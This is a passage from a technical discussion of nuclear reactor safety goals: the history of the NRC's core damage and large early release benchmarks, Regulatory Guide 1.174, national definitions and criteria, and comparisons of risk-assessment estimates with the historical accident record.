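### The number came before the derivation

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the figure of 10⁻⁴ to a 1980 proposal by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the Commission. The calculation from Surry justifies the figure but came at least ten years later.

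Earlier proposals had limited the harm outside the plant. In 1973 the regulatory staff suggested a frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for accidents that exceeded the radiation doses in the siting rules. In 1976 the committee suggested the same limit for accidents about as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. In 1980 it added limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, including a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel.

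The committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melting was much rarer than that, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the analysis too complicated. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release after the fuel had melted, so that safety would not depend on prevention alone.

The choice of 10⁻⁴ was therefore based in large part on what engineers could hope to demonstrate, and was only later checked against the risk of cancer death. The surrogate passes this check by a factor of five, so a goal of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would also have passed.

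The 1986 policy statement proposed, for further study, a guideline that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't make a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year a goal. The staff spent several years trying to define a large release and gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the health objectives.

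### Why regulators preferred the surrogates

Analysts need a Level 3 assessment to compare a plant directly with the health objectives. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, says Level 3 estimates are more complex and take more resources to produce than estimates of CDF and LERF. A company that builds the same reactor at ten sites can reuse much of its Level 1 model, but it needs a separate set of Level 3 inputs for each site.

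The uncertainties also accumulate. Suppose the 95th percentile is 3 times the median for CDF, 3 times for the probability of a release, and 10 times for the harm from a release. If the three are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of their product is

exp(√[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 10)²]) ≈ 16

times its median, compared with 3 for CDF alone. These spreads are invented, but the last one is not extravagant, given how much the probability of early death depends on evacuation.

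Operators can also lower CDF by adding a pump, rewriting a procedure or retraining a crew, and the model shows how much each change would help. They can't control the wind, and they have little control over how many people live nearby. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Level 1 is the type of assessment the NRC uses most often in its decisions.

A surrogate replaces the uncertain part of a Level 3 assessment with one fixed and usually pessimistic value, but the uncertainty remains. Using this value saves work for every plant that it fits. Analysts still have to do Level 3 assessments from time to time to find out whether it fits.

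### From a benchmark to a working rule

In June 1990 the Commission told its staff how to use the safety goals. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) quotes the main instructions. The goals defined "how safe is safe enough" and therefore how far the staff should go in proposing improvements. The staff were to use them for rules that affected many plants, "not to make specific licensing decisions". The Commission also accepted a CDF of 10⁻⁴ as a useful subsidiary benchmark for rules aimed at preventing accidents.

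This gave CDF an official role in decisions about backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already have a license. The NRC must show that a backfit would improve safety substantially and justify its cost, unless the backfit is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules. The safety goals help the NRC decide when further improvement isn't worth requiring.

The Commission widened the use of PSA in a policy statement of August 1995. It had four provisions:

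- The NRC should use PSA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allow, alongside the older rules and multiple layers of protection.
- The staff should use it to remove unnecessary conservatism from requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones.
- Assessments should be as realistic as practicable, and the supporting data should be open to public review.
- The staff should take account of uncertainty when they use the safety goals and subsidiary numbers to judge whether plants need new generic requirements.

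The policy encouraged PSA without requiring it. The Federal Register (1995) summarizes 17 comment letters, 12 of which explicitly supported the main idea. One writer feared that the NRC would use PSA mainly to deregulate, and another feared an extra layer of regulation. The NRC refused a request to use the safety goals to relieve plants of unnecessary requirements, repeating the 1990 instruction against using the goals in specific licensing decisions.

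In August 1996 the advisory committee asked the Commission to derive guidelines for individual plants from the safety goals, and to make the CDF of 10⁻⁴ a fundamental goal, equal in status to the health goals. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, asked the staff in July 1997 to assess the idea. The staff advised waiting until they had finished a guide on using PSA for individual plants, and the Commission agreed that October.

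Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations, returned to the question in 2000 and set out three options. The Commission could make preventing severe core damage a qualitative goal, make a CDF of 10⁻⁴ a fundamental numerical goal, or leave CDF as a subsidiary benchmark. He saw that a fundamental numerical goal would make the Commission's expectations clearer but could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants. Industry representatives had made the same objection at a workshop in November 1999. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that current assessments were valid.

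Travers recommended stating the goal in words and keeping 10⁻⁴ as a benchmark. When Siu and colleagues described the safety goals in 2016, the two health objectives were still the only numerical ones. CDF thus never gained the formal status the advisory committee wanted, but by then it had become central to decisions about individual plants through the guide the staff had finished in 1998.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

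The guide, Regulatory Guide 1.174, applies when a plant's owner wants to change something in the plant's licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments on which its license rests. An owner might ask to test a pump less often or to take longer over a repair. The guide compares the resulting increases in CDF and LERF with these thresholds:

| Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | NRC's usual response |
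|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change, normally without needing a calculated total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF is below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider the change |

The thresholds are 1 percent and 10 percent of the surrogates. If a plant's total appears to be well above 10⁻⁴ for CDF or 10⁻⁵ for LERF, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is tiny.

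Passing the numerical test is only one of five principles. The change must also comply with the regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption or a rule change), preserve several independent layers of protection, and keep adequate safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects. The decision to apply these principles plant by plant clearly departed from the 1990 instruction, and Travers called it a significant policy step.

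The staff also had to decide how to handle uncertainty. Siu and colleagues report that the staff discussed using two criteria, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant wants to test its diesel generators less often. Faults would go unnoticed for longer, so each diesel's unavailability would rise from 2 to 2.5 percent. With the same common-cause share of 3 percent, the probability that both are unavailable would rise from 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.34 × 10⁻³. A loss of grid power happens 3 × 10⁻² times a year, and power then fails to return in time with probability 0.2, so

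ΔCDF = 3 × 10⁻² × 0.2 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

ΔLERF = 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.03 ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year

The increase in CDF is in the middle band, and the plant's total of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ is low enough for the NRC to consider the request. The increase in LERF is in the lowest band.

### Why a difference is less uncertain than a total

Siu and colleagues note that many of the uncertainties in a PSA affect ΔCDF less than they affect the two totals, because the estimates before and after the change come from the same model. The reason is easiest to see with the total written as

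CDF = A + Bx

where x is the probability that both diesels are unavailable, B is the frequency of accidents in which this would lead to core damage, and A is the contribution from everything else. When x changes, A cancels:

ΔCDF = B × Δx

If small pipe breaks actually contribute 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the estimated 3 × 10⁻⁶, the total rises from 10⁻⁵ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, but the increase due to less frequent testing remains 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

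Errors in B do not cancel. If grid failures are twice as common as the analysts think, ΔCDF doubles. If the model leaves out earthquakes, which can cut off grid power and make the diesels essential, B and the calculated increase are both too small. Using a difference therefore helps most when the doubtful parts of the model are unrelated to the proposed change.

Small increases can also add up. Ten separate changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each be in the lowest band, but together they would nearly double the hypothetical plant's CDF. Under the guide, owners and NRC staff should therefore track the cumulative effect.

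### What the surrogates leave out

The health objectives limit the risk to an average individual, so a plant can meet them however many people live nearby. Expected deaths rise with the population, but neither the objectives nor the surrogates account for this.

Unlike the 1986 objectives, the advisory committee's 1980 proposal included limits on total deaths and gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once. For each 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year, the proposal set a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths and an upper limit of ten. Estimates of deaths from pollution from a coal plant with the same output ranged from 10 to 200.

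**Late releases.** The hypothetical plant's late containment failures have a frequency of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, almost three times its LERF. Equipment that prevented all of them would leave both CDF and LERF unchanged. Stopping a late release sooner would also leave both unchanged, although it would greatly reduce the cancer risk at the two-reactor site.

**Land and displacement.** In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of resources such as farmland or an important aquifer, but set no goals because it had no sound basis for particular limits. According to Travers, the safety goals do not address environmental considerations. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no early deaths from radiation. *Reevaluating the Current U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Goals* (Mubayi and Youngblood, 2021) notes that the health objectives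 limit the radiation risk to an average individual, and asks how well such limits constrain the total risk from nuclear power, including harm that radiation does not cause directly.

Defenders of the surrogates reply that CDF and LERF are conservative for the two health objectives and were never meant to cover anything else. The claim that they are conservative is well supported for cancer. The derivation of the CDF surrogate assumes that the containment always fails, so a late release cannot make a plant that meets the surrogate exceed the cancer objective unless the release is much worse than the worst one at Surry. For early death, the claim is probably true of most plants, but it depends on evacuation.

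The claim about purpose is right about land, since the NRC counts property damage and cleanup costs separately when it weighs the costs and benefits of a backfit. The claim is weaker for harm to society, because one of the two 1986 goals explicitly concerns society, and the Commission chose to measure it by an average individual's risk within ten miles. The omission also affects decisions under Regulatory Guide 1.174. A change that made late releases more likely without affecting CDF or LERF would pass both numerical tests. Reviewers would have to catch it using the principle that a plant must keep several layers of protection, which has no numerical limit.

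## How core damage and large early release are defined, and the limits countries set

Regulators compare a plant's CDF and LERF with targets, but they don't all define core damage, "large" and "early" the same way. Whether a plant meets its target can depend on the definitions used.

### Core damage

Siu and colleagues report that NUREG-1150 defined core damage by the water level in the reactor vessel. In a pressurized water reactor, the core counted as damaged once the water had dropped to the top of the fuel and no more water was expected soon. In a boiling water reactor, the water had to drop to 0.6 meters above the bottom of the fuel. Fuel rods in a large power reactor stand upright and are about 3.7 meters long, so more than four-fifths of their length would be exposed by then. Steam rising from the remaining water can cool the exposed fuel for a while.

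Water level is easy to calculate, but the temperature and oxidation of the cladding indicate damage more directly. When American owners examined their plants individually in the early 1990s, some defined core damage by water level and others by cladding temperature or oxidation. Any of these conditions would release much of the gas and vapor that collects between the pellets and the cladding. A common temperature threshold is 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), which is also the limit in the NRC's rules for emergency cooling systems. A 2014 NRC study, NUREG/CR-7177, simulated accidents at three plants and compared when core damage would occur under several such definitions.

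The current American standard defines core damage without a numerical threshold. The glossary of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) reproduces the definition from the 2022 edition, and ASME describes the changes in the 2024 edition as minimal and editorial. In the 2022 definition, the core has lost its water and heated up until "prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage are anticipated". The damage must also involve enough of the core to affect public health off the site if the radioactive material escaped. A few burst rods therefore don't count, but an accident counts as soon as severe damage is expected. Analysts still have to choose a temperature or water level to represent that point in their simulations.

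The standard's definition is written for a core that fails by drying out, but at Chernobyl a power surge destroyed the core within seconds. The preferred definition in the ANS glossary, taken from another standard, is broader and includes cores damaged by being "undercooled or overreactive".

### Core melt, and when the choice matters

Core melt is a more severe state than core damage, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It also has more than one definition. The NRC glossary defines a core melt accident as any accident that melts part of the fuel. The 1987 draft of NUREG-1150 required large portions of the fuel to melt and penetrate the reactor vessel. Three Mile Island was a core melt accident by the first definition but not the second, because the vessel held.

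At Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt 40 minutes after it was first exposed. Simulations of Fukushima suggest that fuel first moved one to two hours after it was first damaged, and that in Units 1 and 3 it took another two to three hours for large amounts to move. These simulated timings deserve some caution. In the same simulations, debris in Unit 2 did not reach the bottom of the vessel, but in 2024 the plant's owner retrieved a piece of melted fuel from beneath the vessel.

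The choice of which stage of an accident counts as core damage affects the core damage frequency (CDF) when the crew might still restore cooling after the core is exposed and the model accounts for that possibility. If the last source of water has failed for good, the core passes through every stage, and the CDF is the same whichever one the analysts choose. Some analysts have argued that the choice makes no practical difference, because an accident bad enough to damage the core will usually melt it before anyone can intervene.

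In the hypothetical plant, suppose the crew has three hours after losing the grid and both diesels before the water reaches the top of the fuel. If power returns at a constant hourly rate, the probability that it is still out after t hours is

P(t) = 0.2^(t/3)

which gives the 0.2 used earlier when t is 3. If core damage instead begins 40 minutes later, P falls to 0.14. The contribution from grid loss drops from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the total CDF drops by 18 percent, although nothing about the plant has changed. The calculation assumes that water arriving in those 40 minutes would save the core. In the slower blackout that Hunter and colleagues simulated, three hours passed between the first exposure of the core and a cladding temperature of 1,200 °C, so the choice could matter more there.

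### What counts as large

The American definition of a large early release sets no numerical threshold, but several other countries use an amount of caesium-137, measured in terabecquerels (TBq, 10¹² becquerels), or a share of the core's contents. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarizes a survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, that shows how much these tests vary. The last column of the table applies each test to a core with 250,000 TBq of caesium-137, a typical amount for a large reactor.

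| Test for a large release | Used in | Caesium-137 needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 TBq of caesium-137 | Canada, Finland, Japan, Romania, South Korea | 100 TBq (0.04%) |
| More than 0.1% of the core's inventory | Sweden (plant owners) | 250 TBq |
| More than 1% of the caesium-137 | Czech Republic (plant owner) | 2,500 TBq |
| People must relocate for a long time | Canada, as an alternative to 100 TBq | Depends on weather and land |

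A release of 100 TBq is small compared with the core's contents and is a tenth of the caesium release in the Level 3 example. In the same weather, it would still leave about 2.2 × 10⁷ becquerels on each square meter at 1 km downwind, enough to give residents about 150 mSv in a year. That is more than seven times the first-year limit for return in the NRC's study, so people there would have to move. But a dose of that size, spread over a year, would not kill anyone within weeks. The 100 TBq test therefore includes accidents that would force people to move but could not kill quickly, which the American definition leaves out.

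Canada also limits "small" releases, meaning those that require a temporary evacuation or exceed 10¹⁵ becquerels of iodine-131. In the Level 3 example, a release of that much iodine gave a person 1 km downwind a substantial dose, so the word "small" could mislead readers who don't know the definition.

### What counts as early

NUREG-1150 counted a containment failure as early if it happened before the reactor vessel failed or shortly afterwards, meaning within a few minutes in a pressurized water reactor and within two hours in a boiling water reactor. The present American test is whether the release comes before people nearby have been effectively protected. A 1997 draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174 seems to have introduced it.

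The Czech definition of an early release covers releases up to 10 hours after fuel damage. Finland counts releases as early if they occur within roughly the first four or five hours after the initiating event. Finland also requires designers of new plants to practically eliminate early releases that would call for protective measures, even those below 100 TBq. Regulators consider an accident practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

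An accident from the NRC's two-reactor study shows how these tests can give different results. After a steam generator tube rupture with a stuck relief valve, the cladding reaches 1,200 °C at about 50 hours, and 1 percent of the core's iodine has escaped about an hour later. The release is early by the Czech test, because it follows soon after fuel damage, but not by the Finnish one, because two days have passed since the tube broke. By the American test, it is early if the evacuation starts two hours late, but not if the evacuation runs smoothly.

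The American test is the closest to the harm that LERF is a proxy for, but a new evacuation plan or a new bridge can change a plant's LERF without any change to the reactor.

### The definitions applied to three accidents

Siu and colleagues give release sizes and timings for the three best-known accidents. Times are in hours from the start of each accident.

| Accident | Iodine-131 released | Caesium-137 released | Core damage | Release | Evacuation begins |
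|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0.55 TBq | Not listed | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1,200,000 TBq | 85,000 TBq | About 0 | About 0 | 10.5 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 130,000 TBq | 11,000 TBq | | | 6 |
| Unit 1 | | | 4 | 15 | |
| Unit 2 | | | 77 | 109 | |
| Unit 3 | | | 42 | 66 | |

The release at Three Mile Island was early by any of the tests, but it wasn't large. The iodine released was less than a thousandth of Canada's threshold for a small release. Canada's other test, whether the release requires a temporary evacuation, is harder to apply. The governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, but the release itself may not have required an evacuation.

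Chernobyl released 850 times the 100 TBq threshold, starting almost at once. The 10.5 hours the table gives for evacuation is doubtful, since histories usually say the evacuation of Pripyat, the nearest town, began about 36 hours after the explosion. Either way, the release began before the evacuation. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the world's only large early release, but note that this takes some judgment. Nobody off the site died of acute radiation effects, so the classification depends on such deaths having been possible.

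The release at Fukushima was 110 times the threshold, but it was not early by any of these tests. Unit 1 came closest, with a release that began 11 hours after core damage, one hour past the Czech limit, and nine hours after the evacuation started. The result of the American test is less clear than it looks in the table, because the first evacuation order covered only people within 2 km. The authorities extended the zone to 10 km at about 15 hours and to 20 km at about 28 hours, so many people farther out had not left when the release began. Those closest to the plant, who would have been at the greatest risk of early death, had already been told to leave.

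Fukushima therefore counts toward CDF and LRF but not toward LERF. A country that relies on CDF and LERF has no measure that distinguishes Fukushima from an accident in which the core melts and the containment holds. After the accident, Japan adopted a 100 TBq criterion, which Fukushima's release exceeded.

### National criteria

In the table, a limit is a value a plant must not exceed, and an objective is a value to aim for. All figures are per reactor-year and come from the survey that Gordon and colleagues summarize. Where the survey doesn't distinguish between existing and new plants, the table repeats the value for both.

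| Country | CDF, existing plants | CDF, new plants | Large releases, existing plants | Large releases, new plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Limit 10⁻⁴, objective 10⁻⁵ (owners) | Objective 10⁻⁵ | LRF objective 10⁻⁶ (owners) | LRF objective 10⁻⁶ |
| Finland | Objective 10⁻⁵ | Limit 10⁻⁵ | LRF objective 5 × 10⁻⁷ | LRF limit 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hungary | Limit 10⁻⁴ | Limit 10⁻⁵ | LRF or LERF limit 10⁻⁵ | LRF or LERF limit 10⁻⁶ |
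| India | Limit 10⁻⁶ | Limit 10⁻⁶ | LERF limit 10⁻⁷ | LERF limit 10⁻⁷ |
| Japan | Objective 10⁻⁴ | Objective 10⁻⁴ | LRF objective 10⁻⁶ | LRF objective 10⁻⁶ |
| Netherlands | Limit 10⁻⁶ | Limit 10⁻⁶ | None listed | LERF practically eliminated (limit) |
| South Korea | Objective 10⁻⁴ | Objective 10⁻⁵ | LERF objective 10⁻⁵, LRF objective 10⁻⁶ | LERF and LRF objectives 10⁻⁶ |
| Switzerland | Limit 10⁻⁴ (law), objective 10⁻⁵ (law) | None listed | LERF objective 10⁻⁶ | None listed |
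| United States | Objective 10⁻⁴ | Objective 10⁻⁴ | LERF objective 10⁻⁵ | LERF objective 10⁻⁵ |

Switzerland is the only country for which the survey names a law as the source of the numerical criteria. Elsewhere, the criteria come from regulators or plant owners. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria of this kind, and the British regulator sets targets for doses and deaths instead.

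Sources label some of these values differently. The survey lists India's values as limits, but Gordon and colleagues describe them as indicative. The slides by Roewekamp, Gordon and Dang (2026) label the Swiss LERF value "Limit / Objective", while the paper of the same title, *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, labels it an objective.

Targets for new plants are often ten times stricter than those for existing ones because a separate cooling system or a stronger containment is easier to add during design. Adding one to a finished plant may require cutting through concrete.

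### Why the same number can be strict or loose

Gordon and colleagues see strong convergence between countries, with typical values of about 10⁻⁵ for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for large releases. But countries count different things, so similar numbers are weak evidence of similar safety requirements.

The hypothetical plant has a LERF of 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the Swiss objective of 10⁻⁶. Its late containment failures have a frequency of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. If each of those released more than 100 TBq of caesium, the plant's LRF would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times Japan's objective of 10⁻⁶. A late failure that released half a percent of the caesium would count towards Japan's objective, but the Czech definition excludes releases that small, whether early or late.

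The scope of a limit matters as much. The reactor in the NRC's two-reactor study, as it stood in 2012, would meet a CDF target of 10⁻⁴ if the target covered only internal events and floods, but not if it also covered fires, earthquakes and high winds. For new plants, France sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for all causes except malicious acts and an objective of 10⁻⁶ for internal events alone. India's LERF limit of 10⁻⁷ is the lowest in the table, but it covers only internal events at full power. Switzerland also has an objective of 10⁻⁵ for fuel damage frequency, which includes accidents in the spent fuel pool as well as those in the core.

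Regulators also differ in how they use CDF. Testing the hypothetical plant's diesels less often would raise its CDF by 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC would consider a request for this change, the Czech criteria would allow it, and South Korea would require a detailed assessment. The increase is more than twenty times what Switzerland normally accepts, and Hungary allows no increase in risk from plant changes. The Netherlands limits CDF at any moment to 10⁻⁴, which the hypothetical plant would exceed each time it took a diesel out of service for repair.

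A target per reactor-year does not account for how many reactors a country has. If every reactor exactly met a CDF target of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, a country with a hundred reactors would expect one core damage accident per century, while the Netherlands, with one power reactor, would expect one in 10,000 years.

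## Reported frequencies compared with the accidents that have happened

Targets for CDF and LERF are useful only if the estimates that owners compare with them are roughly right. One check is to divide the number of accidents by the total years that reactors have run. The result is usually higher than the frequencies from the assessments, and people disagree about why.

### What the assessments report

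Siu and colleagues collected CDF estimates that American plant owners had sent to the NRC, most of them from 2008 or later. These estimates cover internal events, fires and external hazards for reactors at power. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer compilation of CDFs, mainly for pressurized water reactors, which covers internal events but excludes floods.

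| Reactors | Metric and scope | Range per year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 American | CDF, all hazards | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 55 American | LERF, all hazards | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New designs (2016 list) | CDF | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Not given |
| 26 American | CDF, internal events | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | About 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 11 Japanese | CDF, internal events | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
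| 18 of new design (2026 list) | CDF, internal events | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The highest CDF just reaches the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, but the highest LERF is three times the guideline of 10⁻⁵. For the 26 American reactors, Narukawa and colleagues report a mean of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, although the values they list average 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Their compilation can't replace the 2016 figures, because it covers fewer hazards and 23 of the 26 American values come from license renewal applications filed before 2016.

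The figures for new designs come from assessments made before the plants existed. Twelve of the 18 values in the newer list are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the figure for a single design, the Westinghouse AP1000. Only two of the 18 reactors were built. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.6* (2025) describes an assessment of this kind for a small boiling water reactor. The company aims for a CDF of 10⁻⁶ and a large release frequency of 10⁻⁷, and it uses generic failure data from American industry because the design has no operating record.

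### What the accident counts give

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated core damage frequencies from the historical record. Siu and colleagues list results by Cochran, by Gallucci, by Kaiser, and by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence.

| Estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran 2011, all power reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
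| Cochran 2011, boiling water reactors with Mark I or II containments | 3 (Fukushima Units 1 to 3) | 1,900 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Cochran 2012, all power reactors | 6 | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Kaiser 2012, all power reactors | 3 (Fukushima as one) | Not listed | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues 2012, all power reactors | 4 | 14,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gallucci 2012, American inland sites | 6, plus near misses | 14,000 worldwide | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
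| Gallucci 2012, coastal sites worldwide | 6, plus near misses | 14,000 worldwide | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The results differ by a factor of twenty, mostly because the researchers counted different accidents. Cochran's 11 accidents include partial melting in a small sodium-cooled test reactor and in three gas-cooled reactors. In five of the 11 cases, the owners repaired the reactor and ran it again. Removing the accidents that Cochran's later list marks as questionable leaves six and halves the estimate. Lelieveld and colleagues counted only accidents with the highest international severity rating, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. This leaves out Three Mile Island, so their figure is closer to a frequency of large releases than to a CDF.

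The highest estimate covers only reactors with the same general type of containment as those at Fukushima. Any group chosen because it has just had an accident will look dangerous, so this figure is a poor guide to the other reactors in it.

Counting Fukushima as one accident instead of three lowers the estimate based on six accidents from 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the estimate for the boiling water group from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Since CDF is a rate per reactor, three is the right number for calculating an average. But a single tsunami damaged all three cores, so an uncertainty range that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

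### One accident in 3,839 reactor-years

With so few accidents, the uncertainty in a count matters as much as the estimate itself. Siu and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior distribution (what the analyst believed before seeing the data) with the probability of the data at each possible frequency λ. If R accidents happen in T reactor-years, the result is

p(λ) ∝ λ^(R + α − 1) × e^(−(T + β)λ)

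with a mean of (R + α)/(T + β). The numbers α and β describe the prior. For American light-water reactors up to 2013, R is 1 (Three Mile Island) and T is 3,839. Siu and colleagues set α and β to zero, a common way of expressing near-total ignorance. The distribution is then a simple exponential curve,

p(λ) = T e^(−Tλ)

and the frequency at percentile q is −ln(1 − q)/T:

5th percentile: 0.0513 ÷ 3,839 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year

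Mean: 1 ÷ 3,839 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

95th percentile: 3.00 ÷ 3,839 ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

The 95th percentile is nearly 60 times the 5th, and the assessments' average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is well inside that range. Using the Jeffreys prior from the Level 1 section (α of ½) would raise the mean to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the 5th percentile to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Including Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit whose fuel partly melted in 1966, would roughly double the original mean. About 95 reactors have run without core damage since 2013, which brings the total to roughly 5,000 reactor-years and lowers the mean to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

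The American record contains no large early releases, so the estimated frequency depends largely on the prior. Siu and colleagues try three priors meant to add little information and get means of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The worldwide record, with Chernobyl counted as the only large early release, gives 7 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the average LERF that American owners report.

### Whether the counts contradict the assessments

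The NRC's staff reject accident counts as a basis for decisions. They explained why when a member of the public objected that the CDF for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not come from direct experience. Using a count assumes that all reactors are alike in every way that affects the risk, but estimated CDFs range from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ even among American boiling water reactors. Plants have also changed, partly in response to accidents and to the assessments themselves. Studies from the mid-1990s imply an average American CDF of about 10⁻⁴, twice the later figure, although some of the decrease comes from better modeling.

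Critics reply that the counts are higher because real accidents include causes that the models leave out, and that the assessments did not predict what happened at Fukushima. To answer both criticisms, NRC commissioner George Apostolakis started the project that led to the report by Siu and colleagues, so the report is partly a defense of the method. Its point about exchangeability is correct. But a regulator could say after any accident that plants have improved since, and although this means the old rate may not apply, it doesn't show that the new estimate is right.

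An assumed average CDF can be tested against the accident record. The figures in the table are based on three accidents worldwide in 15,182 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) and assume that accidents are independent.

| Assumed average CDF | Chance of at least one accident in the American record | Chance of at least three in the world record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 4% |
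| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 32% | 20% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 78% | 94% |

The American record is compatible with all three values. The worldwide record is hard to reconcile with 5 × 10⁻⁵, especially if the count includes smaller meltdowns. This is evidence against applying the modern American average to every reactor since the 1950s, which the NRC does not do. An average of 10⁻⁴ fits the three major accidents fairly well.

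Japan before 2011 is a clearer case. Narukawa and colleagues cite Apostolakis's phrase "10⁻⁶ culture" for the very low CDFs that Japanese assessments produced. Japanese reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years by then. If the true frequency from all causes had been 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the chance of any core damage accident in that time would have been about 1 in 670. The Fukushima Daiichi accident is therefore strong evidence that the total frequency was higher. It is only weak evidence about the estimates for internal events alone, because a tsunami caused it.

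Component records are a better test because components fail often enough to count and data from similar machines can reasonably be pooled. Siu and colleagues report that failure rates in older assessments generally agreed with later operating data, as did reliability estimates for four of the five system types that the NRC compared. Early assessments that relied on expert judgment for the frequency of initiating events were too pessimistic. Such checks support the inputs to the models, but they can't reveal a missing accident sequence or an overlooked dependence of the kind that worries Wortman and colleagues.

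### The chance of an accident somewhere in the United States

The average CDF from the 2016 compilation underlies the fleet-wide figure given earlier, about 5 × 10⁻³ per year, or roughly a 5 percent chance of core damage in ten years. That figure still holds for the present fleet. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC's oversight program covers 95 reactors, including one that had not yet restarted. The Bayesian estimate from one accident implies a much higher risk. Ten years of running would add 950 reactor-years, and averaging over the whole distribution for λ gives

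P = 1 − 3,839 ÷ (3,839 + 950) ≈ 20%

At the 5th percentile of that distribution, the ten-year chance is about 1 percent, and at the 95th it is about 52 percent.

More operating experience will not soon show which average is right. If the true average is either 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, each year without an accident in a fleet of 95 reactors shifts the odds toward the lower value by only 2 percent. It would take about 150 such years to shift them by a factor of 20. An accident next year would shift the odds toward the higher value by a factor of about five.

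### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Analysts sort the reasons a CDF might be wrong into three kinds:

- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. Analysts give each number a probability distribution, and software draws values from all of them many times to produce a distribution for the CDF.
- **Model uncertainty** concerns the assumptions that link those numbers, such as how the seals of a coolant pump behave when they overheat. Analysts usually change one assumption at a time and see how far the result moves.
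- **Completeness uncertainty** concerns what the model omits. Analysts leave out some risks on purpose, such as sabotage, and others because nobody has thought of them.

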